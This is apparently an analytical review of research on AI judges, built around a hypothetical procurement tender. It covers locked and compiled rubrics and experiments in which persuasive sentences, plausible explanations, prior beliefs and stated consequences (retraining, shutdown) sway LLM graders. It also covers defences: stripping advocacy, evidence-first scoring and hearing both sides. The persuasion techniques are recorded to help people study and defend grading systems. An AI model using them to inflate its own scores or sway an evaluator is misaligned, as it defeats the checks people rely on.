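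In an online appendix, the economists divide the effect of persuasion into two parts. The receiver gains from replacing a poor default account with the true one, then loses from any distortion the persuader adds. A judge that refuses all argument avoids the loss but also forgoes the gain. It makes sense for the authority to hear bidders on what "independent" should mean before it fixes the readings, when it can still learn from their arguments and nobody has seen the bids.

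### How RULERS locks a rubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built RULERS, a system that marks texts against a locked rubric.

A language model first converts the human rubric into a more detailed specification. The model is instructed to act as a compiler and not to invent a new scoring system. One of the test rubrics, for student essays, was a single scale from 1 to 6 on which a 4 means "adequate mastery". The model turned this into four traits: position, evidence, organisation and language. Each trait has score anchors, which describe the levels. For example, an essay needs a clear and insightful position to get a 6 for that trait, and a vague position gets a 2.

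The traits cover 20 checklist items, such as whether the essay explains how its evidence supports its position. Each item has a rule for what evidence the judge must give. The judge must quote a sentence to show that an essay takes a position, but it can cite a paragraph for the order of the argument, and it writes a short diagnosis with supporting quotations for overall flow. If no quotation could settle an item, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the essay for a person to review.

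Software then computes a hash of the whole specification. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. The compiling model might produce a different specification on another day, so the stability comes from using one frozen version for every essay.

To mark an essay, RULERS divides it into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge gives each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. The result for a trait is

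trait result = sum of its item marks / (2 × number of items)

which software stretches to the trait's scale and rounds. It also checks that each quotation really appears in the passage that the judge cited.

Hong and colleagues follow one essay through the system. In it, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who carried aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave the essay 2 for using evidence from the source, quoting the line that shows this, and 1 for explaining how the evidence supports the argument. All eight pieces of evidence passed the check, and the four trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3.

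In the last stage, calibration, RULERS learns from 200 human-marked examples how its results correspond to human scores, because a judge may be consistently stricter than human markers. A regression produces a provisional score, and a second step adjusts the spread of scores to match that of the human scores. Both steps then stay fixed. The student's essay received a 4, the same as its human mark. In this example the regression also used the essay's length, so two essays with identical checklists could receive different scores.

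The quotation check catches a judge that invents evidence, but it cannot establish whether a genuine quotation proves the point. If a bid said "our laboratory is fully independent", that sentence would pass.

### What locking added

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other ways of prompting a judge, using four datasets and four models, all of them now old. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large errors count much more than small ones. RULERS did best in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. On student essays with GPT-4o, it scored 0.71, against 0.49 for the best alternative. On summaries, CheckEval, a simpler checklist method, beat RULERS with both Llama models, scoring 0.26 against 0.21 with one and 0.46 against 0.45 with the other.

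This comparison favours RULERS, because it was calibrated on 200 human-marked examples and the alternatives were not. The researchers therefore gave the same calibration to the simplest method, in which GPT-4o-mini reads the rubric and gives a score. RULERS still did better on all four datasets, but calibration alone closed more than half of the gap on summaries and on texts generated from data. With only 100 examples, the calibrated simple method beat RULERS on summaries, 0.37 to 0.34.

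To see what each part contributed, they removed one at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Student essays | Summaries | Language learners' essays | Texts from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| Rubric reinterpreted each time | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| No evidence checks | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| No matching to the human spread | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

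Locking improved results by between 0.02 and 0.07. The standard errors for the unlocked version are between 0.02 and 0.05, so none of the four differences is convincing by itself, though all four favor locking. Matching the spread of human scores helped at least as much on every dataset.

These numbers measure accuracy when nobody is lobbying the judge. The closest Hong and colleagues came to a stress test was reversing the order of the rubric or paraphrasing it, and RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable. A paraphrase that keeps the rubric's meaning is a much weaker challenge than an argument designed to change it. They did not test RULERS against an advocate, so it is reasonable to expect that it resists lobbying, but this has not been measured.

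### A rubric compiled into a graph

RULERS mainly fixes what the judge should look for, while *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) fixes how the judgments combine. A language model that has seen the task and the rubric, but none of the responses, writes a small program in the form of a graph. Some nodes have the judge assess one criterion each, and others apply ordinary arithmetic or logic. For instance, one node might average the scores for factuality and completeness, and the next might cap the result if the response fails on safety. A last step converts the outcome into a score or a preference.

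Before any judging starts, software rejects a graph that contains a loop, lacks an input or connects incompatible kinds of value. The judge then answers the questions about individual criteria, and the program carries out the remaining steps in a fixed order that anyone can replay. An advocate can no longer argue that exceptional completeness should outweigh a safety failure, but can still argue that no safety failure occurred, because a language model decides that when it reads the response.

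With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method matched the human reference score exactly more often than its rivals on four datasets, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. With GLM-4.7 as the judge, it was 1.0 point behind the best rival on the one dataset tested. The graph also beat a plain weighted sum of the same criterion judgments by 0.4 to 5.8 points. This is some evidence that the structure helps, although *From Structure to Validity* found no consistent benefit from changing only how scores combine. The comparison provides little evidence about locking, because the weighted sum was also a fixed rule.

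The experiments also did not include an advocate or even a reworded rubric. The researchers compiled a new graph for every test instance and accepted the first one that passed the software's checks. In a contest this would be a mistake, because two bids could be judged under different rules for combining the same criteria. The authority should compile the graph once, read it and use it for every bid.

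### Freezing the words and freezing the reading

A hash guarantees that the judge gets the same words each time, but the judge may still interpret them differently. If the frozen checklist includes "an independent laboratory tested the product", the bidder can still argue about what "independent" means. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric may produce an equally vague specification.

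The compiling model can also resolve an ambiguity without flagging it. The researchers compiled each rubric three times, and almost every checklist item had support in the original. But the kind of evidence the items required varied a good deal. For summaries, the number of items that required a sentence-level quotation averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. An interested party who controlled this step could compile repeatedly and freeze the version it preferred. Someone without a stake should approve the final text and keep every draft.

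For the tender, the authority might lock an entry that defines a laboratory as independent if the bidder did not own, manage or control it on the day of the tests. The authority would also specify that a 30% holding with two of seven directors does not amount to control, and require the bid to include an extract from the ownership register. This deals with the ambiguous word, one borderline case and the laboratory that changed hands before the deadline, but not with problems the authority failed to foresee.

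One way to prevent arguments about what a criterion means is to score responses with code instead of a language model. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate each criterion into Python code once, and the code then scored responses by itself. On a dataset of arguments, the best program picked the better response 91% of the time, compared with 76% for a language model applying the written criteria. On medical answers, the best program was right 53% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Both program scores come from the best of nine variants on each dataset, chosen after the results were known, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

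Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without meeting their intent. For the tender, code that looked for the phrase "independent laboratory" would be immune to lobbying, but a bidder could easily fool it by including the phrase.

### When submissions change the graders' minds

The main objection to locking is that people often don't know what they want until they see some submissions. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool for writing criteria and grading the output of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria, sometimes in response to a single output. If people normally work out standards this way, a rubric frozen on the first day will preserve their early misunderstandings.

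The Thai bar exam strengthens the objection. The gap in its grading regulation became apparent only when the examiners marked real answers, and freezing the regulation more firmly would not have helped.

Honest learning looks the same as favouritism. An examiner who relaxes a requirement after reading an impressive answer may have learned something about the requirement or may just like the answer, and possibly cannot tell which. An AI judge that changes its reading after a bidder's argument raises the same doubt. So graders need, as far as they can, to work out what the criteria mean when nobody stands to gain from the result.

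Pilot submissions allow that. The authority can mark bids from an earlier tender, along with the invented ones from its search for ambiguities, and revise the criteria as often as it likes before the lock. The 200 human-marked examples that RULERS needs for calibration could also serve as pilot submissions, provided that the markers note where the rubric was inadequate and the authority compiles the rubric only afterwards.

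Pilots are easy to run, but they reveal only the gaps in the rules that their submissions raise. If a gap affects one submission in 50, a random pilot of 30 submissions has a 55% chance of missing it, and a pilot of 100 still has a 13% chance. Invented cases improve the odds of catching gaps that somebody can imagine.

The rubric also needs a default rule for cases that the readings do not settle. The simplest default is to count the criterion as unmet, but this gives every rival a reason to argue that the rules don't cover the bidder's case, just as counting it as met would give the bidder a reason to do so. A better default is to send the question to a named official who learns the facts about the laboratory but not the bidder's name, its score or the effect on the ranking. This imitates the hiring experiment, in which people set the criteria before they knew whom the criteria would help.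 It works less well in a small market, where the official may recognise the laboratory.

An amendment that applies only to later rounds suits exams and benchmarks that run repeatedly. The current round finishes under the old reading, even if everybody now thinks that reading was a mistake, and the new one takes effect in the next round. Parties then have less reason to lobby, though a company that expects to bid again with the same subsidiary still has some. The delay disadvantages those who submitted before the correction. A contract that the authority awards only once has no later round, so an authority that finds its own reading unacceptable has to cancel the tender and start again.

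An authority that could adopt only one of these measures should keep the default rule, because it is the only one that can still decide how to grade an unforeseen kind of submission after it has come in. With all three, the authority would use pilots to reduce the number of unforeseen cases, the default rule to decide the rest, and amendments to cover those cases in future. This approach is harder to apply to models in training, since they keep producing new kinds of submission and their developers may have to revise the rubric during training.

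### Publishing the readings or sealing them

After fixing the readings, the authority can show them to the bidders or keep them secret until the result. Hong and colleagues caution that a transparent, standardised judge may be easier to game once people learn how it scores, and Dhole and colleagues give a similar warning about explicit code.

How much this matters depends on what the reading requires. If the authority wants separate ownership and a bidder sells its laboratory to comply, publishing the reading has worked. Publishing does harm when the reading is a proxy for something harder to check. A student who knows the examiners look for Section 1023/1 can cite it without understanding what it does.

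Keeping the reading secret is unfair to bidders. A bidder that understood "independent" in the wide sense would find out about the narrow one only after losing. A hidden definition is also hard to reconcile with the *Healthcare at Home* test of uniform interpretation. Publishing the reading lets bidders complain while the authority can still fix the wording, and it makes private lobbying harder. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader who faces several people does better with a different private message for each, and a published reading gives all of them the same text to check those messages against.

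As a middle option, the authority can publish a hash of the file before the deadline, keep the file itself secret and release it with the verdict. Anybody can then recompute the hash and confirm that the readings are older than the bids. The file needs to include a long random string, because otherwise a bidder could hash each of the few likely definitions and see which matched. It should also specify the judge's model version and prompt, as a prediction market could do in its contract, since another model may interpret the same words differently.

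For tenders and exams, there is a stronger case for publishing the readings and sealing only the pilot submissions, which the authority can then use to check the judge. People who stand to lose money or a qualification ought to know how the criteria will be read before they commit. Openness matters less for AI benchmarks, because developers can do good work without knowing the exact checks and would have a strong incentive to train towards them if they did. The operator can publish the general criteria and a hash of the detailed readings, then release the readings when it retires the benchmark.

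## Grading submissions that argue for their own score

The bids arrive after the authority has finalized its interpretation of "independent". One bid contains the test results and a paragraph arguing that its laboratory deserves the 20 points. The AI judge reads that paragraph once, along with the rest of the bid, and rival bidders can't respond to it.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

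In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how such additions affect the scores AI judges give to mathematics solutions. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to college level. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors, and people checked that the reasoning could still be followed. The researchers then added seven kinds of persuasive sentences without changing the mathematics, and 14 AI judges scored every version from 0 to 5.

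The table covers four of the judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each was tested on six benchmarks, giving 24 comparisons per technique. Hwang and colleagues average only the comparisons in which the score rose. The last column gives the average of all 24 published changes, including the falls.

| Technique | What it appeals to | Comparisons with a higher score | Average rise in those | Average change in all 24 |
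|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's earlier verdicts | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Effort that deserves a return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The judge's role | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge's ability | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Popular support | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Hardship | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

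These effects are small. The largest rise for any of the four judges was 8.0%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. The judges were already lenient without persuasion, giving the wrong solutions between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5 on average.

Every judge raised some scores, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that all of them are vulnerable. But GPT-4o raised scores in only 14 of 42 comparisons, and on average it scored the persuasive versions 0.7% lower. GPT-4o mini also lowered most of its scores. At the other extreme, an appeal to authority raised the average score from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B by 53% on one benchmark, though by less than 6% on the other five. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, appeals to consistency raised scores by about 4% in the smallest model, 8% in the next two, 2% in the 14B model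 and 4% in the largest.

Combining two techniques raised scores more than using one. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, and consistency with identity raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%.

The same judge also compared 100 pairs of solutions, in both orders. Solution A won 36% of the comparisons at first and 42% after the researchers added an appeal to consistency to A alone. Solution B's share barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%. Most of A's gain came from comparisons the judge had previously called ties.

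### What mathematics leaves out

A wrong solution is wrong on any reading of "correct". The judges were instructed to give a single score that also covered clarity, completeness and precision. These criteria are vaguer, but praising the grader doesn't improve a solution on any of them. The study therefore shows that judges can be persuaded without reinterpreting the criteria.

An argument about what "independent" means can make the judge more generous in general, as in mathematics, or persuade it to adopt a different reading. The second seems likely to add to the effect, since a judge can recheck a calculation but has nothing comparable to recheck when the rubric doesn't define the term. Some arguments about a reading are right, though, so part of any larger effect would be corrective flips. The mathematics results don't show how large the lobbying effect would be on a vague criterion.

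The experiment also had no correct solutions as a control, so it can't show whether persuasion made the judges worse at telling correct work from incorrect or just more lenient overall. It had no neutral filler as a control either, so some of the change may come from the extra text itself.

### Ordinary explanations do as much as rhetoric

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both controls. Its 14 judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, which they had to accept or reject. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Some were shown alone, and others with a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques.

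On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they were submitted alone and 29.7% when they included a plain justification. Persuasion techniques were no more effective than a plain justification, with a rejection rate of 29.9%. Raters' scores for how rhetorical each technique sounded did not correlate with its effect. An interested party can therefore sway the judges without writing anything that looks like manipulation.

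The judges became kinder to correct answers too, rejecting 12.6% of them with a plain justification instead of 23.3%. Signal detection theory separates the two possible causes. If R is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, r the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve, then

ability to discriminate = z(R) − z(r)

strictness = ½[z(R) + z(r)]

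With the average rates above, discrimination goes from 0.54 to 0.61 while strictness drops from −0.46 to −0.84, meaning the judges were more lenient toward all submissions that included an explanation. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and likewise found a clear loss of strictness and no clear change in discrimination.

Length alone does not explain this, because generic text with no relevant content made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation copied from another question made all 14 judges much stricter. Knowing the answer helped only partly. On easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

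Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them, although Luna rejected fewer on a second dataset, which was the usual result. Operators should therefore measure the effect on the model they use. As in mathematics, the answers were either right or wrong, and the explanations changed how leniently the judge graded, not how it interpreted a criterion.

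### Warning the judge

An obvious defence is to tell the judge to ignore persuasion, which Hwang and colleagues tried with one judge on one benchmark. The warning partly reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make matters worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning.

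Cai and colleagues had somewhat better results with ten judges. Telling them to decide conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to no warning, and telling them to answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction varied by model, from a gain of 22.7 percentage points to a loss of 1.0.

Telling AI judges to grade strictly can also make them less accurate. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added a short "strict grader" preamble to a computer science marking prompt. It made 14 of 17 open-weight models so inaccurate that they fell outside the study's graded band, and three of those stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the problem, not the harsh tone.

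Giving judges an official answer, where one exists, probably helps more than giving them a warning. Hwang's judges had no official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), removing the detailed criteria and mark levels but keeping the official answer raised twelve judges' average score by only 0.016 of full marks. That test did not include persuasion, and a tender has no official answer.

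### Claims the judge already believes

Some submissions have an advantage because the judge already agrees with their claims. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive various arguments were, on a scale up to 7. One model gave 6 to the bare claim that drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19 and 1 to the claim that it can. Neither claim came with evidence, and human raters gave both 1. Across the models, agreement with the judge's beliefs raised scores by up to 3.4 points, and well-argued cases against those beliefs could score as low as 1 or 2.

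To separate the effect of training from the effect of a claim being true, the researchers invented a person and trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising him. The model's persuasiveness rating for the bare statement that he was smart then rose from 1 to 6, while its rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. Because there were no facts about this man, the training alone must have moved the ratings.

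Here the judges came closer to reinterpreting the criterion than in the mathematics study. Some prompts told them to rate rhetoric regardless of agreement, which makes clear what "persuasive" means, but they still scored as if it meant "true". None of the four prompts tested removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation. In 88% of the failures that the researchers analysed, the judge noted that the argument lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. This looks more like a failure to apply the right interpretation than a different interpretation, though ratings and explanations aren't enough to be sure.

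The bias also appeared when models marked essays and debates. Well-written essays lost between 0.24 and 3.40 points because of their conclusions, depending on the model. Asking for explicit reasoning made the bias worse in 40% of conditions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an AI judge rated arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and better supported. This is compatible with the bias because those beliefs belonged to the models that wrote the arguments, not to the judge.

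In the tender, a judge whose training data was full of scandals about companies testing their own products might mark down a subsidiary's laboratory even under the wide reading. This bias would not come from lobbying, so removing arguments from the bid would not help. The authority can check for it by giving the judge equally well-argued cases for and against subsidiaries and comparing the scores.

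### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

A bid can also mention that losing the contract would close a factory. The nearest evidence on whether such a statement affects an AI judge's grade comes from *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Three judges labelled 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The responses were to prompts from two safety benchmarks and a general one. One system prompt was neutral, and the others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

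All three additions made the judges more lenient on average, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points depending on the judge and the consequence. On the safety benchmarks, the largest shift was in borderline responses, where the share that DeepSeek-R1 labeled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Surprisingly, this happened under the deployment prompt, which should encourage caution.

The averages don't show how the two safety benchmarks differ. On HarmBench, 30 of the 36 published shifts are towards leniency. On WildGuard, only 16 are towards leniency, while 13 are towards strictness and 7 are zero. Borderline responses lost an average of 5.9 points on HarmBench and 1.3 on WildGuard. This is consistent with the idea that persuasion has the most effect where the right verdict is least clear, but the evidence is weak.

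A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. Such a search can miss paraphrases, and a mention would not prove influence. Still, an operator should not expect to catch the effect by reading the reasoning.

These sentences were in the operator's own prompt, which bidders cannot edit. The result may not carry over to submissions, because pleas of hardship there lowered scores on average in Hwang's experiment. The operator can at least leave the stakes out of its instructions, which takes no extra work.

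### Removing the advocacy

The authority could remove the arguments from each bid before the judge sees it. Hwang's unaltered solutions show what perfect removal would achieve, but the researchers knew which sentences they had added. A real filter would have to identify the arguments, and if it is a language model, an advocate can try to influence it too.

Removing all explanations from submissions would make the judge stricter without making it better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The results of Cai and colleagues suggest that, without plain justifications, the average judge would catch about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but wrongly reject about 9 more of the 84 correct ones. Fairness is a better reason to remove explanations, because otherwise a bidder who writes a fluent justification gains an advantage over an equally good bidder who does not.

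The explanation is often part of what the grader has to mark. Examiners on the Thai bar exam have to mark the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and a mathematics teacher who gives marks for method needs to see the working. In the tender, if the locked reading requires a separate test team, a description of how that team reports to its own director is evidence, even if it sounds like pleading.

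It therefore makes sense to remove only sentences that serve solely to make one interpretation of a criterion more attractive, along with praise, pleas and claims about how other judges have voted. Evidence of an expert's approval should stay if the authority can check it. The safest way to separate this material is in the form itself. The bidder enters the laboratory's owner, directors' names and reporting line in separate fields, and puts any argument about the meaning of "independent" in a box that goes to whoever has the authority to interpret the term, and not to the judge.

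If a form is impractical, the authority can grade each submission twice, with and without the passages its filter marked, and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of model calls, but it catches both cases where the filter deleted a necessary fact and cases where an argument swayed the judge. The authority has to run the same filter on every bid, and it should keep the originals in case a bidder complains that the filter removed something important.

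### Requiring a quotation for each credited criterion

An operator can instead leave the submission whole and restrict what evidence the judge may use. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations and no verdict. It then scores from those notes alone. The ranking comes last and is based on the scores.

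The researchers wanted to solve the problem of rationalisation, in which a judge responds to something irrelevant and then writes a respectable explanation. Five small judges compared 1,000 pairs of near-equivalent summaries, with each summary labelled as written by a language model or an older program. When asked for an immediate verdict, three of the five chose the summary labelled as a language model's every time. Two of those three also chose the same summary every time after the researchers swapped the labels, so the labels affected the verdicts, but it is not clear that the judges believed them. The explanations also changed, even where the verdict did not.

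Asking the judges to reason through the criteria without locking any evidence often made the label effect larger. With Proof-Before-Preference, the judges returned a tie for 82% to 94% of the pairs, regardless of the labels. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a tie was usually the right answer. Testing on mostly tied pairs also makes the procedure look good, because a judge that nearly always returns a tie has little room to be swayed. The experiment doesn't show how well the procedure picks a winner when one submission is better.

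In a more demanding test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone. At most 2% of verdicts moved towards the altered summary under Proof-Before-Preference, compared with 4% to 11% when the judges gave their verdicts immediately. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and the judges were far weaker than current models.

A judge that collects evidence first can still reach the wrong verdict if it then defers to someone else's opinion of that evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges that could inspect a database to see whether a transfer had worked. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but failed the run after reading a false note from a supposed expert.

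For the tender, the judge would give no credit without a quotation, as in RULERS, and the quotation would have to come from a register extract or a test report, not from the bidder's account of its own merits. The source matters because persuasive sentences are easy to quote. This rule would require at least one extra call per submission and lead to some unfair refusals, since a bid can satisfy a criterion through its overall design without any single passage that proves it. A person should review those cases.

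### Grading criteria separately

Autorubric grades each criterion in a separate call to limit halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. This should also limit the effect of lobbying by keeping the bidder's argument about independence from earning points for price or delivery.

How much this helps is uncertain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, initially found more halo in AI judges than in the less halo-prone group of human raters. On two other essay sets, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. The results depended so heavily on the calibration that the audit warns against comparing such figures across studies.

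Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three AI judges with cheaper classifiers. They ran the judges on 5,003 combinations of submission and criterion, both with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric, and reached the same conclusions either way. Grading each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, although the cost rises far less. Neither study included submissions that lobbied the judge, so it remains unknown whether separate calls keep an argument about one criterion from affecting the scores on others.

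Grading each criterion in isolation can also deprive the judge of context. In *From Structure to Validity*, judges had to identify exactly which criteria a response violated. They did better in all six settings when each criterion came with the broader headings above it than when it came alone. Chen and colleagues point out that isolation also causes a problem when one criterion counts only if another is met. If a tender gives points for thorough testing only when the testing was independent, a judge that sees only "thorough" may award points for testing that wasn't independent.

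An operator can deal with both by including the heading in each call and applying the dependencies afterwards in software. Each call should also contain only the parts of the bid that bear on its criterion. Otherwise the judge reads the paragraph about the laboratory once for every criterion.

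## Hearing opposing arguments about a disputed criterion

Keeping a bidder's argument away from the judge is fair only if a good argument can still count somewhere else. The bidder may be right that a separate team is enough, and the authority may not have settled on an interpretation that covers the bidder's case. Courts handle such disputes by hearing both sides, a duty lawyers call *audi alteram partem*. Suttle and Lillis explain that modern lawyers mostly treat this as each party's right, while classical writers also thought that someone who had heard everyone was more likely to decide correctly.

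Defenders of adversarial trials make the same claim about accuracy. According to *Undercutting Justice* (Agmon, 2020), they argue that competition between lawyers helps a court find the correct interpretation of the law as well as the facts. Agmon focuses on a weakness in this defence, which is that the market gives some people much better lawyers than others.

A fair judge has to be open to argument, because a hearing is pointless if the judge can't change its mind. It also has to decide for itself, because if it always sides with the better advocate, whoever can afford that advocate will win.

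### Split court decisions as a test

Legal disputes are the closest thing to a disputed criterion that researchers have tested. Appeal judges who split on a case often agree on the facts but disagree about what the law requires. Suttle and Lillis used 15 split decisions because competent experts had reached opposite conclusions on each.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They had to argue honestly, keep to the facts supplied and use no more than 300 words. For half of the arguments, the advocate saw only the facts and the central legal question. For the other half, it also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Each advocate wrote five arguments per side in each condition, which comes to 15 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 300 arguments, or 1,200 for all four.

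The 20 judges were different models or the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. The arguments came from different advocates and appeared in random order. The judge then decided the case as a court in that country would. The experiment produced about 24,000 verdicts.

These cases have no agreed right answer, so Suttle and Lillis measured how often each advocate won. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so if the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's pairwise persuadability is

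p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score, p, is the distance between the better advocate's win rate and 50%, and it runs from 0 to 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

Averaged over all pairings, the more successful advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, the range was 63% to just over 90%. The lowest averages owe a good deal to chance, because the formula always uses the win rate of whichever advocate came out ahead. With about 100 trials per pairing, that advocate would win about 54% of the time on average even if the judge ignored the arguments. Still, the advocates' identity had a statistically significant effect on all 20 judges.

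The advocates had no new facts to offer, so this experiment comes closer than the studies of mathematics answers to testing a dispute about interpretation, but it still does not isolate one.

### Two reasons for a low score

A judge can get a low score because it forms its own view, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to tell these apart. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked the judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it the case again in a fresh prompt with only an argument for the side it had ruled against.

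The table shows five of the judges. The win rates come from the trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts.

| Judge | Better advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most unequal pairing | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
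| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano's low score in the two-sided trials makes it look like the most independent judge, but seems to reflect an inability to compare arguments. It changed its verdict 82% of the time after hearing only the other side, and more than half the time when the same two arguments came in the opposite order. Claude Sonnet has nearly the same average, but it usually kept its view after a one-sided argument and consistently favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-5 nano. This looks much more like independent judgment, although an independent judge can still stick to the wrong reading.

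Across all 20 judges, swapping the order of the arguments changed between 11% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 58% (GPT-5 nano) of verdicts. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest judge, gave its usual answer in 92% of runs. Two such runs would disagree 8% to 15% of the time, so its 11% may have little to do with order. For GPT-5 nano, the same calculation gives at most 40%, well below its 58%.

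The one-sided results show why it matters that the opponent can answer. When DeepSeek-chat heard only the case against its original view, it abandoned that view in three-quarters of the trials. A bidder that argues inside its own bid also gets a one-sided hearing. These judges all date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

### What the judges responded to

The hearing works as intended if judges favour an advocate because it raises a legal point they had missed, but if they favour it for its style, the result depends on who wrote the brief.

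To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself. One copy had seen the real lawyers' arguments, and the other had seen only the facts. The copy that had seen the arguments won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself. The benefit was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, which suggests that a good list of points can partly make up for weaker writing.

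They also compared American and Irish cases, assuming that models know more American law. The choice of advocate usually mattered more in the American cases, where a judge should be better able to recognise a sound legal point. That fits the idea that the content of the arguments matters, but there were only five cases per country, so differences between the cases themselves could explain the result.

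Human experts provided little support for the AI judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, slightly better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judges consistently found it least persuasive. The judges evidently responded to something these two readers did not value.

Some judges also systematically favoured certain kinds of argument. All four Qwen judges favoured the side that made more separate points, which won 55% to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer. Across all judges, arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, so purpose arguments could do worse because they are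 used in weaker cases. If judges do prefer textual arguments, though, they will favour the same kind of reading across disputes, and giving both sides equally good advocates won't correct this.

### Simulated jurors and altered laws

Being heard does not always help a party. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each model took on 12 juror profiles with different political views and decided the cases with and without a statement from the defendant, making 432,000 decisions in all. The statements gave excuses, justifications or expressions of remorse. Wu scored each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes.

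Depending on the model, the statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict became harsher. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission, and others pointed to inconsistencies the statement introduced. The average changes were small, at most about 0.6 points on the 15-point scale. Wu did not report how much verdicts varied when the same juror decided the same case twice, so some individual changes may be noise.

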